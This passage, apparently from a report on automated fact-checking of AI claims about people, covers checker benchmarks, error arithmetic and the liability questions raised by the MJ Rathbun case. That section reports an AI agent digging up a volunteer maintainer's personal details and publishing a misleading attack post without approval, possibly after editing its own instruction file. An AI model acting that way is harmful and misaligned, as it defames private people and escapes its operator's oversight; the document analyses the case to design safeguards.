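At the second stage, the program replaces "she" with "Marta Quill" so that each claim makes sense by itself. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 13 of 410 claims still needed the surrounding text. If the draft mentions two women, the program may make a worse error by attributing one woman's conduct to the other, which is harder to notice because the resulting sentence looks clear. Other people may also be named Marta Quill, so the agent should attach her employer or licence number to every claim it sends to the search stage.

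The result of an automated check depends heavily on which sources the program uses. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked AI-written biographies with VeriScore, which compares each claim with ten web search results. When they checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for most of the models.

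At the judging stage, a single "not supported" label doesn't separate claims that a source contradicts from claims that no source mentions. The overview study by Xu and colleagues used five labels: *clear* support, *vague* support, *ambiguous* (the sources conflict), *incorrect* (a source contradicts the claim) and *omitted* (no source mentions it). For example, one overview dated Dan Levy's first feature film as a director to 2024. One cited source gave the same year and another gave 2023, so the claim was ambiguous. An agent should correct or delete a claim that a good source contradicts, but it may only need to search elsewhere for a claim that no source mentions.

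Finally, the agent publishes, rewrites or drops each claim. A rewritten sentence is a new draft, so it has to go through the pipeline again.

### FActScore and SAFE

The pipeline became popular through a test of biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems to "Tell me a bio of" each of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Paid annotators broke the answers into short facts and compared each fact with Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

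*f* = (facts that Wikipedia supports) ÷ (all facts in the biography),

and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Those systems are long obsolete, but some of the findings still matter for designing a checker. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one verdict per sentence would have been too coarse. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training data. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since it gave one for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

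Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. They asked ChatGPT whether each fact was true without showing it any evidence, which is what an agent does when it merely asks its model "Is this true?" This gave an estimate of 90.1% accuracy for ChatGPT's own biographies, compared with the human annotators' 58.3%. Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt lowered the estimate to 65.1%.

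Min and colleagues' best automatic estimates came within two points of the human scores, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. If a checker passes ten false claims and rejects ten true ones, its estimate of overall accuracy is exactly right, but an agent relying on it would publish ten falsehoods. Min and colleagues warn that the estimator is "not perfect in individual judgments".

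In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, released SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague references, removes claims that are irrelevant to the question, and judges each remaining claim using Google searches. On about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies, SAFE agreed with the human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Its advantage probably came partly from searching the whole web, while the annotators had worked from Wikipedia. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

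SAFE's relevance filter would be risky in an agent. If a profile of Quill mentions that a former colleague went to prison, the filter may exclude that claim from checking as irrelevant to Quill, even though the colleague could sue over it.

### Checkers for long research reports

*Deep-research agents* search the web for several minutes and write long reports with citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from these reports, in fields such as public health and education. Its checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, asks follow-up questions about each one and searches again if it hasn't found enough evidence. SAFE, by contrast, mostly judges from short snippets in search results.

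| Checker and model | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported share of claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 59% | about 80% | 24% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 1% | about 22% | 33% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 12% | about 76% | 14% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 8% | about 80% | 12% |

The first and last columns follow directly from the published results, and the middle one is calculated from them. SAFE caught about as many unsupported claims as the best version of DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejected more than half of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues used as a checker, accepted almost everything because it treated a document on the same subject as support. Overall accuracy was 55.9% for SAFE and 87.2% for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5.

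Thorough checking costs more. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or about $12 for a profile with ten claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Prices and models have changed since, but the trade-off probably remains.

These results depend on knowing which claims were supported, and that proved difficult even for specialists. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave to experts with doctoral-level training in the field. Working alone, the experts got 60.8% right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable checking agents. A person who reviews a checker's evidence may therefore do much better than one who works alone.

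For claims about people, the most useful recent evidence is an audit by Amatya and colleagues. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. So a "supported" verdict from such a checker is fairly strong evidence that the pages back the claim, while "not supported" is closer to "unknown". Neither verdict shows whether the pages are correct.

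Results for current models are encouraging but hard to apply to claims about real people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged errors, and is less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the results don't show how often Astra errs in ordinary use. They also measure errors in what the models write, not how well the models check claims. *SciTrue* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 as checkers of scientific claims. Its accuracy on pairs of claims reached 93.5%, but this depended on using the fact that the test's claims came in pairs, a clue that an agent checking a sentence about Quill doesn't have. A test of current checkers on claims about private individuals would be far more useful to operators than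 another one about science.

### Checking citations

The most basic citation check is whether the page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links produced by ten AI systems that dated from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the links didn't lead to a page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. The overall rate was 10.7% for the two deep-research agents and 4.8% for systems that ran a simpler search.

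This problem is largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were dead. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A small model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool also couldn't classify 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors.

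A working link may still not support the sentence beside it. In their overview study, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 overviews. They used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to compare 98,020 claims with the pages Google had cited, and found 11.0% unsupported. For 4.1% of the claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or each other, and for another 7.0% they didn't mention it. Claims that cited more credible sites were not reliably better supported.

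Some of the 11% of claims missing from the cited pages may be true, so the figure is not an error rate. The study also left out social media pages, and support for a few claims may have been behind a paywall. But when the researchers reviewed 100 of Grok's labels by hand, the two mistakes were both claims it had marked as supported, so the real figure could be somewhat higher. About half the searches concerned sport. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an earlier Columbia Journalism Review comparison of eight AI search engines, found them all bad at citing news.

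Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors begin inside three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another and a lead agent writes the report. The steps that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences examined, while one step that combined all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0%. These mistakes include missing citations as well as invented facts, and the systems used different models, so combining documents does not explain the whole gap. The gap still suggests that an agent should extract claims about Quill from each page separately and keep every claim attached to its page.

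In one of the three systems, about 85% of the errors in the final report started with the lead agent. Telling it to avoid uncited information and giving it the original passages instead of another agent's notes raised the share of properly supported claims by 5%. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that small programs built only to check a claim against a passage do this as well as large models, at a fraction of the cost.

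### How many false claims get through

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 claims about people, of which 100 are false. Its checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

- Of the 100 false claims, the checker catches 80 and passes 20.
- Of the 900 true claims, it flags 45 and passes 855.
- It passes 875 claims in total, and 20 ÷ 875 ≈ 2.3% of them are false.

The checker has reduced the share of false claims from 10% to 2.3%, but readers see whole profiles. If a profile contains ten passed claims and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is (855 ÷ 875)¹⁰ ≈ 79%, so about 21% of such profiles contain at least one false claim.

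The share of published claims that are false depends on the draft as well as the checker. If 300 of the 1,000 claims had been false, the same checker would have passed 60 false claims and 665 true ones, so 8.3% of the published claims would be false. Wrongly rejecting true claims also raises this share. With SAFE's rates from the table, 20 of the original 100 false claims would still pass, but only about 365 true ones would, so 5.2% of the published claims would be false.

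Errors about a person are often not independent. If an agent has confused Quill with a namesake, her degree, employer and court record may all be wrong at once. The 875 claims fill about 87 profiles. If the 20 false claims were independent, about 18 profiles would contain at least one. If they came in groups of four, only five profiles would. The chance that a random profile has an error would fall from 21% to about 6%, but the five people affected would each have four false claims to deal with. In the extreme case, where a profile is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance is 2.3%. However the errors are distributed, it can't exceed 22.9%, ten times the rate for a single claim.

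Errors may also be more common in claims about certain types of people. Suppose 775 of the passed claims concern well-documented people and five of those are false, while 100 concern obscure people and 15 of those are false. The overall error rate is still 2.3%, but a ten-claim profile of a well-documented person has about a 6% chance of containing an error, while a ten-claim profile of an obscure person has about an 80% chance. An operator who knows only the average would badly underestimate the risk to private individuals.

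### Shared errors and copied pages

How much a second checker helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it was equally good and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, only four of the 20 remaining false claims would get through, and about 0.5% of the published claims would be false. If it made exactly the same mistakes, all 20 would get through, and the operator would have paid for a second check that caught no additional false claims.

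Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of one leaderboard in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would give about 33%, since each question had three wrong options.

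*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports a result that seems more encouraging. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. The two findings are compatible because the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Llama could answer many of the questions Qwen got wrong. The 9.6% figure is closer to what matters for an agent, and it supports using a checker from a different developer. However, these models are old and small, and models may share more errors as they improve.

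Adding more checkers can lower accuracy. In *SciTrue*, combining the three strongest models gave 72.2% accuracy on pairs of claims, while combining all eight gave 66.2%, because the weaker models added more noise than useful disagreement.

Using a different model doesn't help if both models read the same bad page, or copies of it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several AI models repeated false claims circulating online even after it had published articles about those claims. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a separate model searches the web to test each document's central claim. Under its instructions, that model should prefer the verdict "real" if it finds a real source that materially supports the claim. This should expose an invented study, but a rumour about Quill might pass if two websites repeat it.

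*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) instead gives a fact-checking agent written rules based on human experts' methods, including tests of whether sources are independent and a required search for evidence against the claim. An agent that publishes should also exclude from its evidence its own earlier posts and any later page that repeats their wording. Otherwise, it may treat a false claim it published as confirmation of the same claim.

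### When a search finds nothing

Checkers handle obscure people badly because there is little evidence to find. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the encyclopedia project, examined 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed by evidence fell from 94% to 56%. The share contradicted by evidence stayed below 2%, and nearly all the rest were unverifiable. The paper concludes that for obscure subjects, the model made more claims that the available sources didn't cover, but not more false ones.

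The figures don't establish that. A claim counts as false only if it conflicts with some source, and an invented detail about an obscure person usually doesn't. No page would contradict "Quill left her first job after a dispute with her manager", whether or not it happened. FActScore's steep drop for rarer people is a reason to suspect that many unverifiable claims are wrong, although its annotators also marked claims as unsupported when Wikipedia didn't mention them. For instance, they rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which was missing from his page but appeared on the newspaper's.

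An empty search is stronger evidence against a claim when the claim, if true, would be more likely to appear online. Suppose an agent initially thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true. If the claim is about a prime minister, perhaps 99% of true claims would appear online, and 1% of false ones. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to about 8%. If the claim is about a private engineer, perhaps only 10% of true claims would appear, and again 1% of false ones. The same empty search then lowers the probability only to about 89%.

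The agent shouldn't treat the 89% as permission to publish, since that number comes almost entirely from its starting assumption. It should record the claim as "no evidence found" rather than "false". Searches in other languages may also return fewer results, and *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that language models were weaker fact-checkers in underrepresented languages.

### Abstaining instead of forcing a verdict

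A checker that must answer "true" or "false" has to guess when the evidence is thin. If it can give a probability instead, the agent can leave out every claim below a threshold. The probabilities have to be *calibrated*, which means that about 90% of the claims the checker rates at 90% are true.

Suppose a calibrated checker sorts the same 1,000 claims into four groups. It gives 600 claims a 99% probability of being true, 250 claims 94%, 100 claims 60%, and the last 50 claims 22%. The groups contain 6, 15, 40 and 39 false claims, which add up to 100. The operator can then choose a threshold:

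| Publish claims rated at least | Claims published | False claims among them | True claims omitted | Chance of an error in ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 950 | 61 (6.4%) | 11 | 48% |
| 94% | 850 | 21 (2.5%) | 71 | 22% |
| 99% | 600 | 6 (1.0%) | 306 | 10% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. Moving from the second threshold to the third prevents 15 false claims but omits 235 more true ones, or about 16 for each false claim prevented. That may be worthwhile for accusations but excessive for job titles.

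Abstention can also make a system look better than it is. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with five methods designed to make models more factual. One of them, FLAME, raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the model answered fewer questions, and its share of correct answers over the whole test fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. Another method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, but its biographies averaged less than one claim each. An operator comparing checkers should therefore ask how many true claims each one leaves out.

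Good calibration is hard for claims about people. A common way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. *Too Consistent to Detect* is about errors this method misses because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A checker can also be well calibrated on average but not on serious claims such as accusations. If most of the claims it rates 99% certain are about degrees and job titles, they could be 99% accurate overall while the few accusations among them are right only 80% of the time. An operator would have to test accusations separately, on people as obscure as those the agent writes about.

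Omitting a true claim can mislead readers. In the earlier example of Quill's acquittal, a checker might rate the widely reported charge 99% and the barely reported acquittal 85%. With a threshold of 94%, the agent would publish only the charge. It should link an accusation to its outcome and publish both or neither.

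## Agents that publish without human approval, and who answers for them

A checker protects nobody if the agent can publish without running it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun posted an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib. Its operator said nobody read the post before it went up. The case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh wrote four long posts about it, the agent kept a public log, and the operator later released the agent's instructions.

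### The MJ Rathbun case

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and volunteers review every proposed change to it. They had received so many poor AI-generated proposals that the project began to require that a human stand behind each one and show that they understood the code. The AI agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model to a person's computer and accounts and can let the model work for days.

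On February 10 the agent proposed replacing one of matplotlib's functions with a faster equivalent. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's website, records that the agent first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and that the automated build failed almost immediately. The agent then limited the change to three places it judged safe. By its own measurement, the new code took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, or 36% less time.

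Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human beginners. He had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer writing it up for a newcomer than he would have spent making the change. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed, and looked elsewhere on the web for personal information about him. It then wrote a piece of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its own website and linked to it under the closed proposal. Its log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned.

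GitHub's records show the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The agent posted an apology in that time, but Shambaugh says the attack stayed online afterwards. He estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post rather than his.

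The operator came forward anonymously later that month, calling the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They had also told it to blog frequently, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. Their own messages to it were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to its attack, they wrote "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why.

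Between two denials, the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" is almost certainly missing, since the operator also denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports only the denials, which is also the safer course for an agent summarising the statement. It also quotes the operator's conditional apology.

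### The instruction file

OpenClaw stores an agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against bullying and champion free speech. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the instructions were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, with everything else "fair game". The file had no instruction to check statements about people or to ask before publishing them.

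Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. He also pointed out that some lines have a human's spelling mistakes while others read like AI text, and that the software invites agents to edit the file themselves. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say which model had added or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". They assumed the file had gradually changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

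Operators can hardly rely on an agent's instructions as a safeguard if they don't know what those instructions say. At a minimum, they should keep the instruction file where the agent cannot write to it and save every old version.

### Factual errors and guesses about motive

Much of the attack came from public records. The agent compared its own rejected 36% improvement with a 25% improvement by Shambaugh that the project had accepted. Anyone can check such figures on GitHub. Shambaugh says the post also presented hallucinated details as truth, although he does not list them.

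The passages he quotes contain at least two misleading claims. The first, that he "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", presents a project's rule as one man's decision and omits that the task was for beginners. The second is that he closed the proposal "Not because it broke anything". This was true of his reasons, but readers would conclude that the code had never broken anything, although the agent's own website recorded the failed build.

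The post's harshest claims were about motive. The agent wrote that its code had "threatened" Shambaugh and that his decision was "insecurity, plain and simple". It introduced this part with "Here's what I think actually happened". American courts often treat a guess about somebody's motives as protected opinion if readers can see the facts behind it, as a federal appeals court did in *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993). The two misleading claims weaken that protection here. Shambaugh might well have lost in court, even though The Decoder's headline states outright the legal conclusion that the agent "defamed" him.

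A fact-checker could have corrected both misleading claims, and the attack would still have been nearly as hurtful. The better rule for an agent is to leave out a private person's motives unless that person has stated them. Shambaugh stated his when he closed the proposal, writing that the task was "intended for human contributors".

### How autonomous the agent was

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it. In that case, he thinks the most likely explanation is somewhere between the operator writing a combative file and the agent gradually making its own file more combative. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and let it happen, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

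The 59 hours of activity are good evidence against the last possibility, since few people post at regular intervals for two and a half days. They are much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because a person can give an agent one instruction and leave it running. On that question, Shambaugh relies partly on the agent's later apology and the absence of further attacks, which don't fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble. But no record of the operator's private messages is public, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their part.

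Some readers question whether the agent acted autonomously. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* calls it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary tale at face value and describes a mixture of generated text and human intervention as likely. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's short post *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) lists the case with the word "allegedly". That level of caution seems right, although the operator's account is technically plausible.

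Whether the operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh matters a good deal for liability, since an operator who ordered it would have known what would be published about him, while one who never saw it could be accused only of carelessness. It also matters for prevention, because requiring a human to approve each post would not stop a human who wanted the post. Shambaugh argues that the distinction hardly matters, because easy harassment on command would be as bad as an agent that attacks people unprompted. That may be true for his own safety.

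There is little public evidence of later attacks by agents acting alone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog said she closed a social media page after about 300 bots used her personal information to harass her, but she said a stalker had programmed them, and nobody has confirmed her story. Better-documented cases since then, such as the invented quotations in *Ars Technica*, involved people who published AI text without checking it.

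### Instructions, review and permission

An operator can put a check in the agent's written instructions, in a separate program that reviews drafts, or in the system that controls who may publish.

Written instructions are the easiest safeguard to add, but also the easiest to defeat. Rathbun already had a rule against being an asshole, which was too vague to help. A precise rule, such as "Do not publish anything about a named person without my approval", might have prevented the attack. However, the agent could have deleted the rule from its file, or treated the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" as permission to ignore it.

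A separate review program would have compared the draft with its sources. It should have found the failed build and the project's rule, and it could have rejected every sentence about what Shambaugh felt. But if it checked only for factual errors, the agent might have used its corrections to publish a more accurate attack. The agent must also be unable to skip the review. Rathbun published with ordinary GitHub commands from its own account, so it could have ignored an instruction to call a reviewer first.

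Restricting permission to publish is the strongest of these controls because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent can write drafts but does not have the password for the public website. A separate program has it and publishes a draft only after a named person approves it. The approval should apply only to that exact text, so any later edit must be reviewed again.

The same restriction has to cover every place where the agent can write in public, as well as email to third parties. If the operator had locked only the website, Rathbun could have pasted its accusations into the comment under the closed proposal.

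This operator answered a public outcry with a single short message, and so might have approved the attack without reading past the title. Still, the title alone named a private person and accused him of gatekeeping, and approval would at least have left a record of who allowed its publication.

### Approving hundreds of drafts

Approval works less well when one person oversees many agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook had more than 1.6 million registered agents, while researchers at the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human owners. That is about 35 agents per owner after excluding a million accounts that one researcher said he had used his agent to register, or about 94 with them included. Many of the remaining agents may have been idle.

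Suppose one reviewer receives 300 drafts in an eight-hour day. That leaves 96 seconds for each, enough to read a short profile of the engineer Marta Quill but not to open the licensing register. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the day's drafts would take 50 hours. The reviewer will probably start approving drafts out of habit, especially if the first few dozen are fine.

The reviewer has more time for each draft if a program first picks out the ones that accuse somebody of something. Suppose 12 of the 300 do, and the program flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 288. The reviewer then gets about 26 drafts a day and has more than 18 minutes for each. But the program still misses 0.6 accusations a day on average, or about 219 a year, and nobody reads those before they go out. An operator can reduce that number by holding every draft the program can't clearly classify, but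 the reviewer then has more to read.

The reviewer also needs to see each claim next to the passage or register entry that supports it. An operator can test the review by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, with a safeguard that stops them from being published. If the reviewer approves 12 out of 20 of these drafts, the approval step is mostly a formality.

### The operator's responsibility

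The operator is the most obvious person to sue. In Canada, someone who aids, assists and advises in publishing a libel can be liable for it. Reingold and colleagues think a court could apply this rule to a person who gives an agent its role and objectives or fails to add safeguards. They add that an individual could be liable for rules that make an agent more likely to disparage people. Rathbun's instruction file would be useful evidence in such a lawsuit.

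An American plaintiff who is a private person would argue that the operator was negligent. The operator gave an agent a website, told it to blog often and to answer people without asking first, and had no process for checking what it wrote about people. In a case under California law, the 2026 statute described earlier would stop the operator from blaming the agent's autonomy.

A comment from the agent's account argued that an operator bears less responsibility than an employer, because an employer can discipline staff while an operator can only add a note to the prompt. This is a poor argument because an operator can also switch the agent off, which Rathbun's operator did not do for six days.

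In the same comment, the agent stated both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself. Text from an agent is therefore weak evidence of who controlled it. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses a similar difficulty in Starbuck's suit against Google, where Starbuck hopes to use the output of Google's chatbot to help prove that Google acted with actual malice.

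*When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026), a November 2026 article by the investigative journalist Jamie Satterfield, covers a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content. A person defamed by an agent would have to answer the headline's question first. Anyone relying on the case should check who the defendant is and whether a judge has ruled, because a suit against the person who posted the content would be more relevant to operators' responsibility than one against a software company.

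### The developers' responsibility

At least two kinds of developer contributed to Rathbun's post. OpenClaw's makers supplied the software that let a model act, and one or more AI companies supplied the model. A plaintiff could argue that OpenClaw should have required human approval for public posts by default. Its makers could reply that it is free software that anyone can alter, and that the operator chose to let the agent post without approval.

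A claim against a model company would be difficult because the operator switched between several companies' models, and the public record does not show which one wrote the attack. Even if the operator's logs identified the model, the company behind it might have seen only a few requests for an angry blog post, with no sign that an agent would publish the result.

HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a blog post from a Berlin internet research institute, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for building or running a system that can produce harmful ones. It argues that the second kind may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would say. Using it would make it easier to hold somebody liable, but a court would still have to divide the blame among the software's makers, the model company and an operator who had customised both.

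HIIG also cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of certain general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights. It counts OpenClaw agents among those models, which seems doubtful, since OpenClaw is a program that calls models made by others. The duties apply only to the most capable models. The company behind such a model might have to consider the general risk of automated smears, but this would not by itself entitle Shambaugh to damages.

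### Section 230

GitHub hosted the attack. In many countries, a host can be liable if it leaves a libel online after someone complains. American hosts have much stronger protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Section 230 bars courts from treating a website, or a user of one, as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

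The leading early case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), also involved an anonymous attacker. In 1995 somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The posts gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, and furious strangers called him day and night. A federal appeals court held that America Online was immune even though Zeran had told it about the posts.

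A website loses immunity for content when it helps to create the unlawful part. In 2008 another appeals court held that a flat-sharing site could be liable for questions it required users to answer about their sex, sexual orientation and children, because the site had written the questions.

Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 immunity covers AI-written text. Those who think it does, such as the law professor Jess Miers, argue that a model responds to a user's prompt and draws on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. Opponents reply that the model composes new sentences, so the company behind it is at least partly responsible for creating them. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it was never meant to cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that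 such output might fall outside the law, but the Court did not rule on the question. A Senate bill introduced that year would have explicitly excluded generative AI, but Congress did not pass it.

The case against immunity looks strongest for fabrications and mergers. If an AI system copies a forum post about Quill word for word, the accusation came from the forum user. If it combines her biography with another woman's criminal record, as Bing did with the two Battles, the false connection is its own. For the people and companies involved in a case like Rathbun's, Section 230 would probably work out as follows:

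| Who | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A site that hosts the agent's post | Almost certainly | Someone else supplied the text |
| The operator | Probably not | The operator chose the agent's role and gave it somewhere to publish |
| The company that made the model | Disputed | Its model composed the words, but for someone else's agent |
| A person who reposts the text unchanged online | Usually | The law protects users as well as websites |
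| A news site that repeats the accusation in its own article | No | Its staff wrote the article |

An operator might claim to be only a "user" passing on text from a model company. That claim is difficult to defend because the words "in whole or in part" allow both parties to be responsible for the same text.

The last row matters to any reporter who relies on an agent's post. Haynes Boone imagines a college football player who sues a journalist, a newspaper and an AI company after the AI system attributed a namesake's misconduct to him. The AI company might raise Section 230, but the newspaper would have to defend its own article under the ordinary rules on fault.

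### Anonymous operators and traceable agents

These laws are of little use to someone who can't find the operator. Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, writes that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an OpenClaw agent is running on. He couldn't, but a court may be able to. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge to order companies to hand over records that could identify the operator. GitHub may have login addresses, and a model company may have payment details.

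Judges do not grant such orders automatically, because anonymous critics also have a right to speak. Under an influential 2001 New Jersey decision, *Dendrite International v. Doe*, the plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous speaker and produce enough evidence to support each part of the claim. This costs money and may still fail to identify an operator who hid their address or ran an open model at home. The plaintiff also has little time, because companies delete logs and many states allow only a year to sue for libel.

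A person's claim to be the operator also needs checking. Shambaugh asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This proves that the person controls the account, but not who they are or that their version of events is true.

After the attack, Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents, on operators' liability and on tracing who owns an agent, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues had already considered identifiers that would show when an agent is involved in an interaction, along with monitoring and activity logs.

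In practice, a platform could publicly label each agent account and keep a private record of its operator, which it would disclose only under a court order. People could then run agents under a pseudonym, but anyone they harmed could still seek their identity through a court. GitHub's terms of service have long allowed a "machine account" if a human sets it up and takes responsibility for its actions, but that person only has to give a valid email address. Moltbook asks for an X account, which doesn't have to be verified either.

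Labels would miss some of the worst offenders, because anyone can remove an identifier from open-source software, and an operator planning a smear would register the agent as a person. Strict identity checks might catch more of them, but would also expose whistleblowers and other people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Platforms could concentrate on accounts that behave like agents, such as those that post at regular intervals for 59 hours, and ask their owners to verify their identity before posting again.

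An honest operator can already use an agent's website to name the person responsible for the agent and give a contact address that a human reads. Shambaugh had to publicly ask every OpenClaw user to check whether the agent in his case was theirs.

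## Correcting a false claim after publication

A complaint sent to an operator's contact address can serve as *notice*, a message telling a publisher that a particular statement is false, and can quickly change the operator's legal position. Suppose an agent writes that Marta Quill has lost her engineering licence, and she emails the operator a link to the board's register, which lists the licence as active. The first publication may have been an innocent mistake, but if the agent publishes the claim again a week later, Quill can argue that the operator knew it was false.

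### What notice proves

How much a notice proves depends on what it contains. In *Harte-Hanks*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the press need not believe a denial, however vehement, because people routinely deny accusations. If Quill had written only "This is a lie", the operator could say that it still trusted its source. But Quill included a link, which the operator can check in a minute. If the operator chooses not to, it starts to resemble the editorial director in *Harte-Hanks* who would not listen to the tape.

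In American law, actual malice depends on what the publisher knew when it published. The Supreme Court held that *The New York Times*'s failure to retract when L. B. Sullivan demanded it was not enough to prove malice. Most states also treat a web page as published once, on the day it first appears. A complaint about an existing post therefore does little to show what the operator knew when the post went up, although some courts have accepted a refusal to retract as one piece of evidence.

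Notice that a claim is false matters much more if the publisher then repeats the claim, and AI systems can repeat it without anyone deciding to. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so each answer that repeats the claim after the complaint is arguably a new publication. An agent that repeats the claim in another post has certainly published it again.

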